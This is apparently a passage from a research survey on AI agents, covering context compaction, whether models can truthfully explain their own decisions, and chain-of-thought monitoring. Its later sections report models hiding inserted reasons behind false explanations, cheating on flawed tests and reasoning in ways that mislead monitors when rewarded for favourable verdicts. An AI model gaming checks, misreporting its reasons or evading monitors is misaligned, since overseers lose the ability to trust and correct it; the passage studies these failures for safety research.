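*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage. It compared agents that kept their full history with agents that summarised it whenever it passed a low threshold, often 12,000 to 36,000 tokens. On six sets of long tasks, summarising changed the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by between −3.3 and +4.4. In an extreme version, the agent wrote a new summary after every action. On a standard set of 500 software repairs, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared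 with 84.4%.

The two studies differ in several ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that *CompAct-Bench* gave agents almost no spare steps to find lost details again. Both results fit the theorem, which limits what a summary can hold but doesn't determine how much a task requires. Belcak and colleagues also describe a task in which compaction must eventually cause failure. An agent tosses coins with a tool and must later report the result of one particular toss. If its summary has a fixed size, it will eventually lose some of the results.

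### Repeated steps and invented plans

If lost facts were the only problem, compaction would do little harm where an agent can look everything up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents handle tasks such as sending messages. The apps keep their data, so an agent can usually fetch what it has forgotten.

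On 147 tasks, agents succeeded less often with summaries than with their full history. They also became less consistent, solving some tasks in one run and failing them in another. At three of the four context sizes tested with both methods, deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising had a clear advantage only at the smallest size, with a success rate of 72.8% compared with 42.2% for deletion.

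Min and colleagues then tested what agents did right after a compaction. For each of 590 compactions, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, using the context from either before or after the compaction. This gave 4,640 short runs. The agent's first action produced an error in about 11 more runs per 100 when it had the summary than when it had the earlier context. With the summary, it also repeated earlier requests more often, especially from the second action onwards.

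In another test, they sampled the agent's next action 24 times for each of several versions of its history. They compared the action probabilities with those under the full history, using total variation, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary and all the recent messages in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered the recent messages, and 0.289 when the agent had neither those messages nor a summary of them. Summarising the recent messages therefore closed only about 40% of the gap between leaving them out and keeping them in full.

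Agents with summaries also had trouble stopping. Min and colleagues went back to the point where a run had ended and asked the agent again for its next action. At the smallest context size, the agent ended the task 44.6% of the time with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% when the oldest messages were deleted without a summary.

These experiments show that compaction does harm in ways other than permanently losing facts about the apps. The summaries may still have left out information the agent needed, such as whether it had already sent a message. When an agent sends the same message twice, the summary may have omitted the first one, or the agent may have failed to use a summary that mentioned it. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate these causes from each other or from summaries that describe the agent's progress wrongly.

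Summaries can also add things that never happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected the compaction instructions of 29 agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them, which means the model writing the summary has to make plans as well as record events. They also examined 26,881 entries in summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent. Of the entries that gave exact names or numbers, 3.4% had no source in the tools' results or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of the entries that listed work still to do.

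In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary listed the next step as sending the friend the film list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't requested. Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs and traced 29 to an action that carried out an entry in a summary. In 22 of those, no tool result supported the entry, and in three more a tool result contradicted it. Language models labelled the failures using written rules, so the counts are approximate.

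Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found a different pattern in web searches and software repairs, where omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused. In one search, the agent was considering three people as possible answers, but the summary listed only two as still to check, and the third was the right answer. The studies may differ because omissions matter less in AppWorld, where agents can fetch most facts again.

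### What the remedies preserve

Min and Chen propose removing doubtful entries from the summary. After each compaction, a small model checks whether every entry contains something from a tool's results or from the previous summary, and a program deletes the entries that don't. The program leaves the remaining entries and the user's instructions unchanged. On two sets of tasks with two models, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

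By the data processing inequality, deleting entries from a summary can't add information about the past. It can still help, because agents tend to treat a guess in the summary as an established fact. In one example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line in two of three runs. When a program removed that entry from the summary, the agent went back to the user's words and correctly changed the answer for meditation to "no" in all three runs. The program checks only where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Entries without a source were correct about as often as the others, so the program also deletes many correct ones.

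Slipstream checks the summary for omissions before the agent loses the original history. While one copy of the model writes the summary, the agent continues with its full history for two to four steps on average. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in those steps and has any missing detail added back. In Tirmazi and colleagues' game, this would mean that some of the questions arrive before the summary is final. Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction. In software repairs, 88% of the errors that compaction caused first appeared within three steps, but the summary can still omit a detail that the agent doesn't need until an hour later.

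Min and colleagues used a similar idea to improve the instruction for writing summaries. They compared several summaries of the same history by how many errors and repeated requests followed, and had a model revise the instruction to favour the better ones. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the success rate was 77.1%, compared with 71.4% for the best existing method and 85.7% without compaction.

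Structured eviction deletes selected parts of an agent's history instead of summarising the whole. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system in which the agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action, and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, a program deletes the oldest actions first, because their effects remain in the files. It deletes exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it, and it never deletes a user's messages. The remaining history is original text, apart from short notes that the agent wrote at the time.

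With this system, an agent worked through 89 tasks in one session of 80 million tokens and solved 68.25% of them on average, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. These tasks were independent, so the agent rarely needed anything from earlier ones. Semenov and Dorofeev also tested a series of related tasks on the Linux kernel. After the first task, ordinary compaction kept a description of the new code but lost the details needed to connect the next piece to it, so the agent had to explore the code again. Structured eviction kept those details. This was a single comparison, and later in that series the agent with structured eviction got stuck in a loop until a person helped. The method also depends on correct labels, since an agent that forgets to note a dependency may lose something it needs.

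*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that summarises only the messages since the last compaction and discards everything older, so it never summarises a summary. The agent keeps recent messages in full for longer, but after two compactions it has no direct record of anything before the first.

Retrieval preserves the most, because the agent can go back to the stored transcript after a question has come up. The minimum summary sizes no longer matter, since the summary isn't the only source. Belcak and colleagues point out that this solves their coin-toss problem, because an agent that can search every stored message can look up any toss. Their evidence that agents can search well comes from long documents, where agents that read selected parts nearly always did at least as well as agents that received the whole text. Searching one's own transcript may be harder if the summary gives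 no hint of what to look for.

Rereading old text also takes time, because the model has to process it again. Chai and colleagues avoid this by storing the activations the model has already computed, in ordinary memory or on disk. At each step, their system loads the blocks of activations that seem most relevant, so the agent doesn't have to decide to search. On a set of long coding tasks, the success rate rose from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%.

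Any form of retrieval can miss the relevant passage. If an agent has to start the search itself, it may also have no reason to look for a user's warning that the summary left out. Keeping all user messages word for word reduces this risk, and they usually take up little space compared with tool results.

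## Can a model tell from its transcript why it acted?

A model can sometimes tell from its transcript why it acted, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that it has done so. If the refund agent is a language model with its transcript still in context, and the customer asks why it refused, it can draw on the words in the transcript, the activations computed for those words, and general knowledge of why shops refuse refunds. The customer usually can't tell from the answer which of these the model used.

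If the agent wrote "eleven returns this month, probably fraud" before refusing, it can repeat this when asked why it refused. The data processing inequality applies fully to an answer based only on the transcript. General knowledge can make such an answer more believable, but it adds no information about this case.

A model's weights and a complete transcript determine its activations, so the data processing inequality doesn't prevent the model from giving a complete and correct account of its decision. It prevents this only if tokens are missing, for example because the software deleted an agent's reasoning before a customer asked for an explanation. Otherwise, a wrong explanation means that the model either failed to extract the available information or extracted it and wrote something else.

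*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its decision in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given. The model doesn't rerun the decision and observe it, so the explanation may not use whatever drove the decision. The model could instead work out a likely story from the answer alone.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked a Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model replied that it had jotted down words, pictured a savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read aloud, and the description most likely came from what human writers say about their work.

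In Comșa and Shanahan's other example, an older Gemini model had to estimate whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting it answered correctly, reasoning that its replies had been consistent and unsurprising. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting caused the style of the replies and the style led to the answer. Others require a route for introspection that doesn't pass through the model's written output. Under either definition, anyone else with the transcript could have made the same inference.

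### How much fits into a word

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at one position, takes far more bits to store. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives an example with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times the survey's figure of about 15 bits for a token. A 500-token explanation carries at most about 8,300 bits, a fifth of what it takes to store that one state.

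Most tokens carry far less information than the maximum, because the text before them makes them predictable. If the agent gives "refused" a probability of 98% and "approved" 2%, the word it picks carries 0.14 bits on average.

The 40,960 bits are storage space, though, not extra information about the customer. The written word leaves out how the model arrived at it. An agent that favours refusal by 98% to 2% and one that favours it by 51% to 49% will usually both write "refused", so a reader can't tell a clear case from a close one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the same loss in written reasoning. If the hidden state represents several plausible next steps, the model writes down only one.

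The model is better placed than a reader of the text, because it can look up cached activations from earlier positions when it writes its next words. Most of the experiments below test whether it makes good use of them when someone asks for an explanation.

### Explaining a choice that never happened

Some questions about a model's past have no answer in its activations either. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models a list of ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one they had chosen.

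Every run had the same transcript up to that question, so the model was in the same state each time, yet its answers were spread over all ten options. The model can't have been recalling a choice made earlier in the run, because runs that ended in "3" and runs that ended in "7" were identical until the software picked the answer's token at random.

When the context stated the secret choice from the beginning, the models assigned that option about 99.9% probability, so they can retain a choice that exists. In another version, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added that pick to the transcript. The model's later answers matched the pick about 99% of the time, and its explanations justified whichever option had come up. When the context supplied both a choice and a reason for it in advance, the model gave the supplied reason.

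This affects how we should read an agent's account of a close decision. If the refund agent favoured refusal by 51% to 49%, its activations can explain why both outcomes were likely, but not why this customer got a refusal, because a random draw decided that. An explanation that gives a decisive reason is therefore wrong, even if the reason is sensible.

A model can't always tell whether it wrote the transcript, either. If it didn't, it is in the same position as any other reader when it explains the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written earlier messages attributed to them. Some recent models recognised part of the inserted text but missed much of it, and their answers depended on surface cues such as formatting. Some were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded.

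### Detecting a planted concept

Testing whether a model can report on its activations requires a case in which the answer can't be inferred from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created one by changing the activations directly. He recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as a representation of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the representation to its activations on some trials, and asked what it noticed.

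A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly before otherwise mentioning the word. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time over 50 words. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything, and neither did Anthropic's other publicly released Claude models. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

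Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it acted. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had also added the concept of bread to its activations for the earlier sentence. Adding the concept of a random other word, or adding "bread" after the model's answer, did not have this effect.

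The text was the same in all these cases, so the model must have been using its earlier activations. But it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. An answer can therefore depend on a real internal state and still contain an invented explanation of it.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured such an effect in bits. They planted one of nine concepts in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed the opening of a conversation whose wording was fixed. They stopped before asking the model about it, so the only trace was in the cached activations. When they asked a plain question, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to earlier activations, planting a concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

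They also asked the model which concept they had planted. The opening text was identical whichever concept it was, so it held 0 of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits about the answer. They recovered up to 1.66 bits from the model's activations just before the final layers, using the best of 24 ways of asking. Much of that signal faded in the final layers, so the model's answers contained less information about the concept than those activations did.

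This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the cache was side information. If the server had deleted the cache and recomputed the activations from the tokens, the planted concept would have vanished. These experiments test whether a model can read its own activations, but because nobody plants concepts in ordinary use, they don't show that an ordinary run contains information missing from a complete transcript.

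Researchers disagree about how much a model can read of its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that it may only detect that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with an instruction to be obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish one from an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

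A signal that indicates only "something is odd" can't explain the 1.66 bits, since it would be the same for all nine concepts. But Qwen identified the concepts unevenly, recognising "programming" almost every time and never recognising "cats" or "bread". Models seem able to extract some information from their activations, but unreliably, and the results depend heavily on how someone asks. Naming a strong, artificial signal is also much easier than working out which of several considerations made the difference in a decision.

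### When the reason is in the text

Models can fail to report a reason even when it is written in their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each request had one item that appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers, such as Einstein for this one. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some of the reasons were hateful, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and others were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups use his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

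| Model | Item in list, hateful reason (%) | Item in list, mild reason (%) | Admitted hateful reason (%) | Admitted mild reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models mostly gave other explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. If the software had removed the reasoning before the follow-up question, the models could only have guessed. But Qwen3-235B gave the mild reason 71% of the time, and the mild reasons are too specific to guess that often, so it must usually have had access to them. Its much lower rate for the hateful reasons suggests that whether a model reports a reason depends partly on how acceptable the reason would seem.

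*What Would Falsify It?* notes that when a model's explanation leaves out the real cause of an action, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so only examining the activations could distinguish them. Hao and colleagues found strong activity in directions associated with flattery and deception while the models gave false explanations. This correlation is consistent with the models hiding something, but doesn't establish that they were.

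Models' explanations also change in response to things that should make no difference. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task, in which a program rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a reassuring message.

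After a model used the tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, and none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The soothing description alone was enough to lower ratings, which fell by 1.29 points when Szeider paired it with a neutral reply. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even after an instruction to ignore such language and report only on progress.

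Szeider leaves open whether the ratings are inaccurate or whether the description changed the internal state and the ratings accurately reflect that change. Either way, an operator would be wrong to take a falling rating as a sign of progress.

A model that candidly admits a bias is not necessarily less subject to it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged authors' ages and then had to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 explanations contained some form of the word "stereotype". Those explanations may well have named the right bias, but the stereotype affected DeepSeek V4's judgments more than any other model's.

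### Right answers with wrong steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether written reasoning can be trusted when it ends in the right answer. It uses made-up school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The researchers trained small models only on correct solutions needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

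At 15 operations, only 0.5% of the right answers had invalid steps. At 23 operations, the model answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly, and 750 of those answers, or 31.6%, had invalid steps. Over half of the 750 would have looked fine to someone who checked only the form and the arithmetic. The mistake in these was usually a step that used the wrong quantity, which a reader could find only by comparing the steps with the problem.

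Some of these are near misses. For example, a step that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands counts as invalid even if both are 21. All calculations wrap around at 23, which makes correct answers by luck more likely than in ordinary arithmetic.

In the same study, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions in which they had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences into nonsense. With about 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model never wrote a valid solution but still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without writing any steps. The scrambled text evidently helped the model reach the answer, although no reader could have followed it as an argument.

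The models had only 124 million weights, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The study also did not test whether the written steps caused the answers, and an invalid derivation might even be an accurate record of a flawed calculation. The study does show that a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps above it are sound. Inferring sound steps from a right answer was nearly safe on familiar problems but much less safe on harder ones.

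### People who explain choices they didn't make

People also confidently give reasons that can't be the real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

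In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen and ask them to explain their choice. Petter Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers, and they missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer swapped in for it as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

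Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice rather than the text in front of them. They had evidently kept some memory of that choice, which is side information that wasn't on the page.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, telling them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. When their original reasoning was still in the context, nine almost always objected. When their first reply had been only a letter, some did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. The letter was still in the transcript, so the model failed to use information it had.

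### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Someone may also hold a well-founded belief without being able to say what it is based on. In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described Sally, who once read in the science pages of a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Is she still justified in believing it?

Goldman thinks Sally's belief is justified because she acquired it from a reliable source and memory preserved it. Tyler Burge and others also hold that memory can preserve a belief's justification without preserving the evidence. On these views, Sally wouldn't be justified if she had read the same thing in an unreliable tabloid, even if her present state of mind were exactly the same.

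Earl Conee and Richard Feldman object that only evidence a person has now can justify a belief. They think Sally can keep hers because she has other evidence. She seems to remember the fact clearly, and she has reason to think her memory is usually right. But she would have the same evidence if she had read the tabloid, so on their view she would be just as justified. Gilbert Harman argues that because nobody can keep track of the grounds for everything they believe, it is reasonable to keep a belief until one has a positive reason to think its grounds were bad.

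The question is whether a past difference that left no trace in a believer can affect what the believer ought to think now. An agent faces a practical version of this question when it works from a summary that lists a customer as a fraud risk without giving a reason. On Harman's view, the agent could keep relying on the entry until something casts doubt on it, while on Conee and Feldman's view, it should ask how reliable such entries usually are. That reliability can be measured, and Min and Chen's count of entries without a source showed that it depends heavily on the kind of entry.

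On any of these views, Sally cannot say what her evidence was. If she answers that she must have read it somewhere reputable, she is reasoning from what she usually does, and she would give the same answer if she had read it in the tabloid. The agent is in the same position if the customer asks what made it suspicious.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

A model's explanation of its decision is evidence about the real reason if the model would probably have explained it differently had the reason been different. Suppose the refund agent refuses a request for one of four equally likely reasons, one of which is suspected fraud, and then says it suspected fraud. If it says this in 80% of the cases where suspected fraud was the reason and in 20% of the others, its statement raises the chance that this was the reason from 25% to 57%. If it says this in 80% of cases whatever the reason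 was, the chance stays at 25%. The explanation may read the same in both situations, but in the second it is plausible and fits the log without being evidence about the reason.

An explanation can carry information without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network describes a model's activations in English and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it describes them correctly. Similarly, a reader could infer "refused" from a reason that a program had made up.

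An operator can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the agent's stated reason for refusing a request is eleven recent returns, the operator can delete the returns from the record and run the request again, several times if the model's choices are random. If refusals become much rarer, the returns mattered. If the refusal rate stays the same, the explanation is doubtful, although a second reason may have been enough by itself to cause the refusal.

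The results of such tests can also serve as training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two models that were trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and both became considerably better at it. However, according to the paper, there is no known case of such training carrying over to an entirely new setting, so good explanations of refunds wouldn't guarantee good explanations of anything else.

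An operator can test whether the model is drawing on anything besides the words in the transcript by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the decision. If the second model does equally well, there is no evidence that the first model used its own activations. Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tasks in which models had seemed to report on their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better.

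## How much can a monitor learn from a model's written reasoning?

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and look for signs of a property such as cheating on a task. How much this helps depends on how much information the reasoning contains about that property and how much of that information the monitor uses.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, discusses why monitoring a model's reasoning could work and why it might fail. It gives two reasons to expect that reasoning will reveal misconduct. First, today's models can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before they write a token, so on a hard enough task the longer chains of steps have to pass through the text. Second, models tend to think out loud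 even when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

A monitor's ability to learn from written reasoning may depend on how developers currently train models. Korbak and colleagues think this ability could fade if developers reward models for reasoning in a certain style, greatly scale up training that rewards only the final result, or adopt designs that let models reason without writing text. They also point out that the reasoning a model needs for a hard task may not reveal misconduct.

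### A limit on the gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn these ideas into theorems about four things: the prompt, the reasoning, the output, and the property that the monitor has to detect. The model writes its reasoning after reading the prompt, and writes its output after reading both. The property depends only on the prompt and the output. An example is whether a program gives the right results only for the test cases that the model has seen. For a given prompt, the other three form a Markov chain:

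reasoning → output → property

Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, which know all the relevant probabilities and always choose the likeliest answer. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the reasoning. The gain is the difference between their accuracies, and

gain ≤ √(2 · I(property; reasoning | prompt)).

Information here is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats of information about the property, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

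The proof starts with a single prompt and a single piece of reasoning. An ideal monitor's chance of being right equals the probability of the likeliest answer. Reading the reasoning can raise that chance by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to the square root of twice the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones. Averaged over everything the model might have written, the relative entropy is the mutual information. The formula follows because the average of several numbers' square roots never exceeds the square root of their average.

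The limit can be halved because the total shift counts every change twice, once as a gain for some answers and once as a loss for others. With 0.02 nats, accuracy can therefore rise by at most 10 percentage points. This is close to the best possible limit. If the odds of cheating are even and the reasoning always moves them to 60–40 in one direction or the other, the reasoning provides 0.0201 nats and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

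Anwar and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the reasoning must contain at least 0.12 bits of information about the property for a monitor to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

### Why shared information isn't enough

A model's reasoning must share information with its output to help a monitor detect a property of that output, but even reasoning that shares a lot of information with the output can be useless for detecting a particular property.

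Suppose the refund agent, while reasoning about a reply to a customer, chooses a formal or a friendly tone with equal probability and then writes the reply in that tone. The monitor must detect whether the reply gives the wrong deadline for returns, a mistake that is equally common in both tones. If the reasoning never mentions the deadline, it shares 1 bit of information with the reply but contains 0 bits about the mistake.

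In general,

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = I(property; reasoning | prompt) + I(output; reasoning | property, prompt).

This follows from the chain rule, because the reasoning provides no further information about the property once the prompt and output are known. In the example, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the reasoning can inform a monitor about the property only if it shares information with the output. However, all of the shared information may be in the last term, which is about other features of the output.

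This makes part of Korbak and colleagues' hope more precise. If a model needs its reasoning to solve a task, the reasoning must share information with the output, but none of that information has to concern misconduct. Anwar and colleagues give a programming example in which the reasoning describes a correct algorithm, but the program crashes because of a detail the model decided only when it wrote the code, such as copying a large table of numbers each time a function runs.

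The data processing inequality implies that an ideal monitor that reads the output does at least as well as one that reads the reasoning, but only for properties of the output. The refund agent's reasoning may state why it refused, which is not a property of the word "refused". Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the model or its computation, such as whether the model knows that someone is testing it.

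### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging the property

Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. Suppose a monitor reads the refund agent's reasoning and has to predict whether the reply will break the shop's rules. It may misread the reasoning and expect the wrong reply, or it may predict the reply correctly but misunderstand the rules.

Anwar and colleagues call the first error the information gap and the second the elicitation error. They measure each as a relative entropy, in nats, between what the monitor believes and the true probabilities. Compared with the ideal monitor, a real one loses at most

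√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

in accuracy. If each error is 0.01 nats, the loss is at most 20 points.

The proof treats the monitor as if it first predicted an output and then judged it. By the chain rule, the relative entropy for the predicted output and the verdict together is the sum of the two errors. By the data processing inequality, discarding the predicted output can't increase relative entropy, so the relative entropy for the verdict alone is at most that sum.

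The two errors have different remedies. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a model that reasons accurately in French while the monitor knows no French. That monitor needs to get better at reading this particular model, perhaps by studying examples of its reasoning and answers. If the monitor were a copy of the model, it would have no information gap, because it would predict the output with exactly the right probabilities. It could still misjudge whether that output breaks a rule. A clearer definition, a more capable monitor or more computing time may help with that error.

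Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgment to be the larger problem with current models. *OwlSight* (2026) notes that researchers have worked less on improving the monitor than on making the reasoning more informative.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training can make reasoning more informative, in three environments where a model could earn its reward by cheating:

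- **Python:** The model wrote short programs and saw two of the three tests for each. Passing those two earned the reward, even if the program failed the third.
- **Mathematics:** The model solved hard problems, but the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- **Lean:** The model translated mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. The reward required only that the result was valid Lean code, so a trivial statement with a different meaning also earned it.

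The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 and used another copy of Qwen2.5 as the monitor. In some runs, the model earned an extra reward whenever the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that it wasn't cheating. In others, the model also earned a reward for reasoning that shared more information with its output.

Calculating this information reward doesn't require anyone to label which answers are cheating. The model answers each prompt 16 times, and the calculation compares how likely each answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all 16 pieces of reasoning. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 nats, before an adjustment for the answer's length.

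The table shows the percentage of verdicts that the monitor got right and the percentage of answers that were cheating, both at the end of training. For the last row, the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

| Rewards | Python: monitor right | Python: cheating | Maths: monitor right | Maths: cheating | Lean: monitor right | Lean: cheating |
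|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 92 | 96 | 32 | 99 | 16 | 85 |
| Task, monitor | 28 | 72 | 6 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| Task, monitor, information | 89 | 12 | 94 | 1 | 51 | 26 |
| Task, monitor, true labels | 94 | 5 | 94 | 1 | 81 | 6 |

In mathematics and Lean, the monitor was usually wrong even when the model had no incentive to deceive it. Rewarding the model for a favourable verdict made the monitor less accurate in all three environments. Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating.

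The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on how common cheating is. With the information reward, the monitor was right 89% of the time in Python, 94% in mathematics and 51% in Lean. A monitor that always answered "not cheating" would have been right about 88%, 99% and 74% of the time. These figures alone therefore don't show that the monitor learned anything useful from the reasoning.

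The drop in cheating is better evidence, because cheating was still at 72% or more when the monitor's reward was used without the information reward. The reasoning also became more complete. Anwar and colleagues had a language model score it from 0 to 4, using a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Adding the information reward raised the completeness score from 1.7 to 2.6 in Python and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics. Readability scores were close to 4 in every case, even in the Lean runs where the monitor was wrong 99% of the time, so readable reasoning can still leave out what a monitor needs.

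A model could also earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of the reasoning traces contained the whole answer, apparently because the model was writing drafts. Removing all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any environment.

Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B. Cheating fell from 98% to 18% when they added the information reward to the other two. But with the information reward, Qwen solved only 71% of the Python tasks properly, compared with 78% when its reward covered all three tests, and 19% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24% when the checker accepted only right answers.

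The information reward doesn't target any particular property. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds to the reasoning, no property becomes harder for an ideal monitor to detect, and at least one becomes easier. But training may also remove some of the reasoning, and the property that becomes easier to detect may not be the one an operator cares about. The information reward was less effective in a fourth environment, where the model earned a reward for making the monitor misjudge its work. With one version of the monitor's instructions, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the reasoning.

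### Reasoning compared with actions

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI score monitors in a way that doesn't depend on how common misconduct is. They multiply the share of misconduct the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that flags 80% of the misconduct and clears 90% of the innocent cases scores 0.72.

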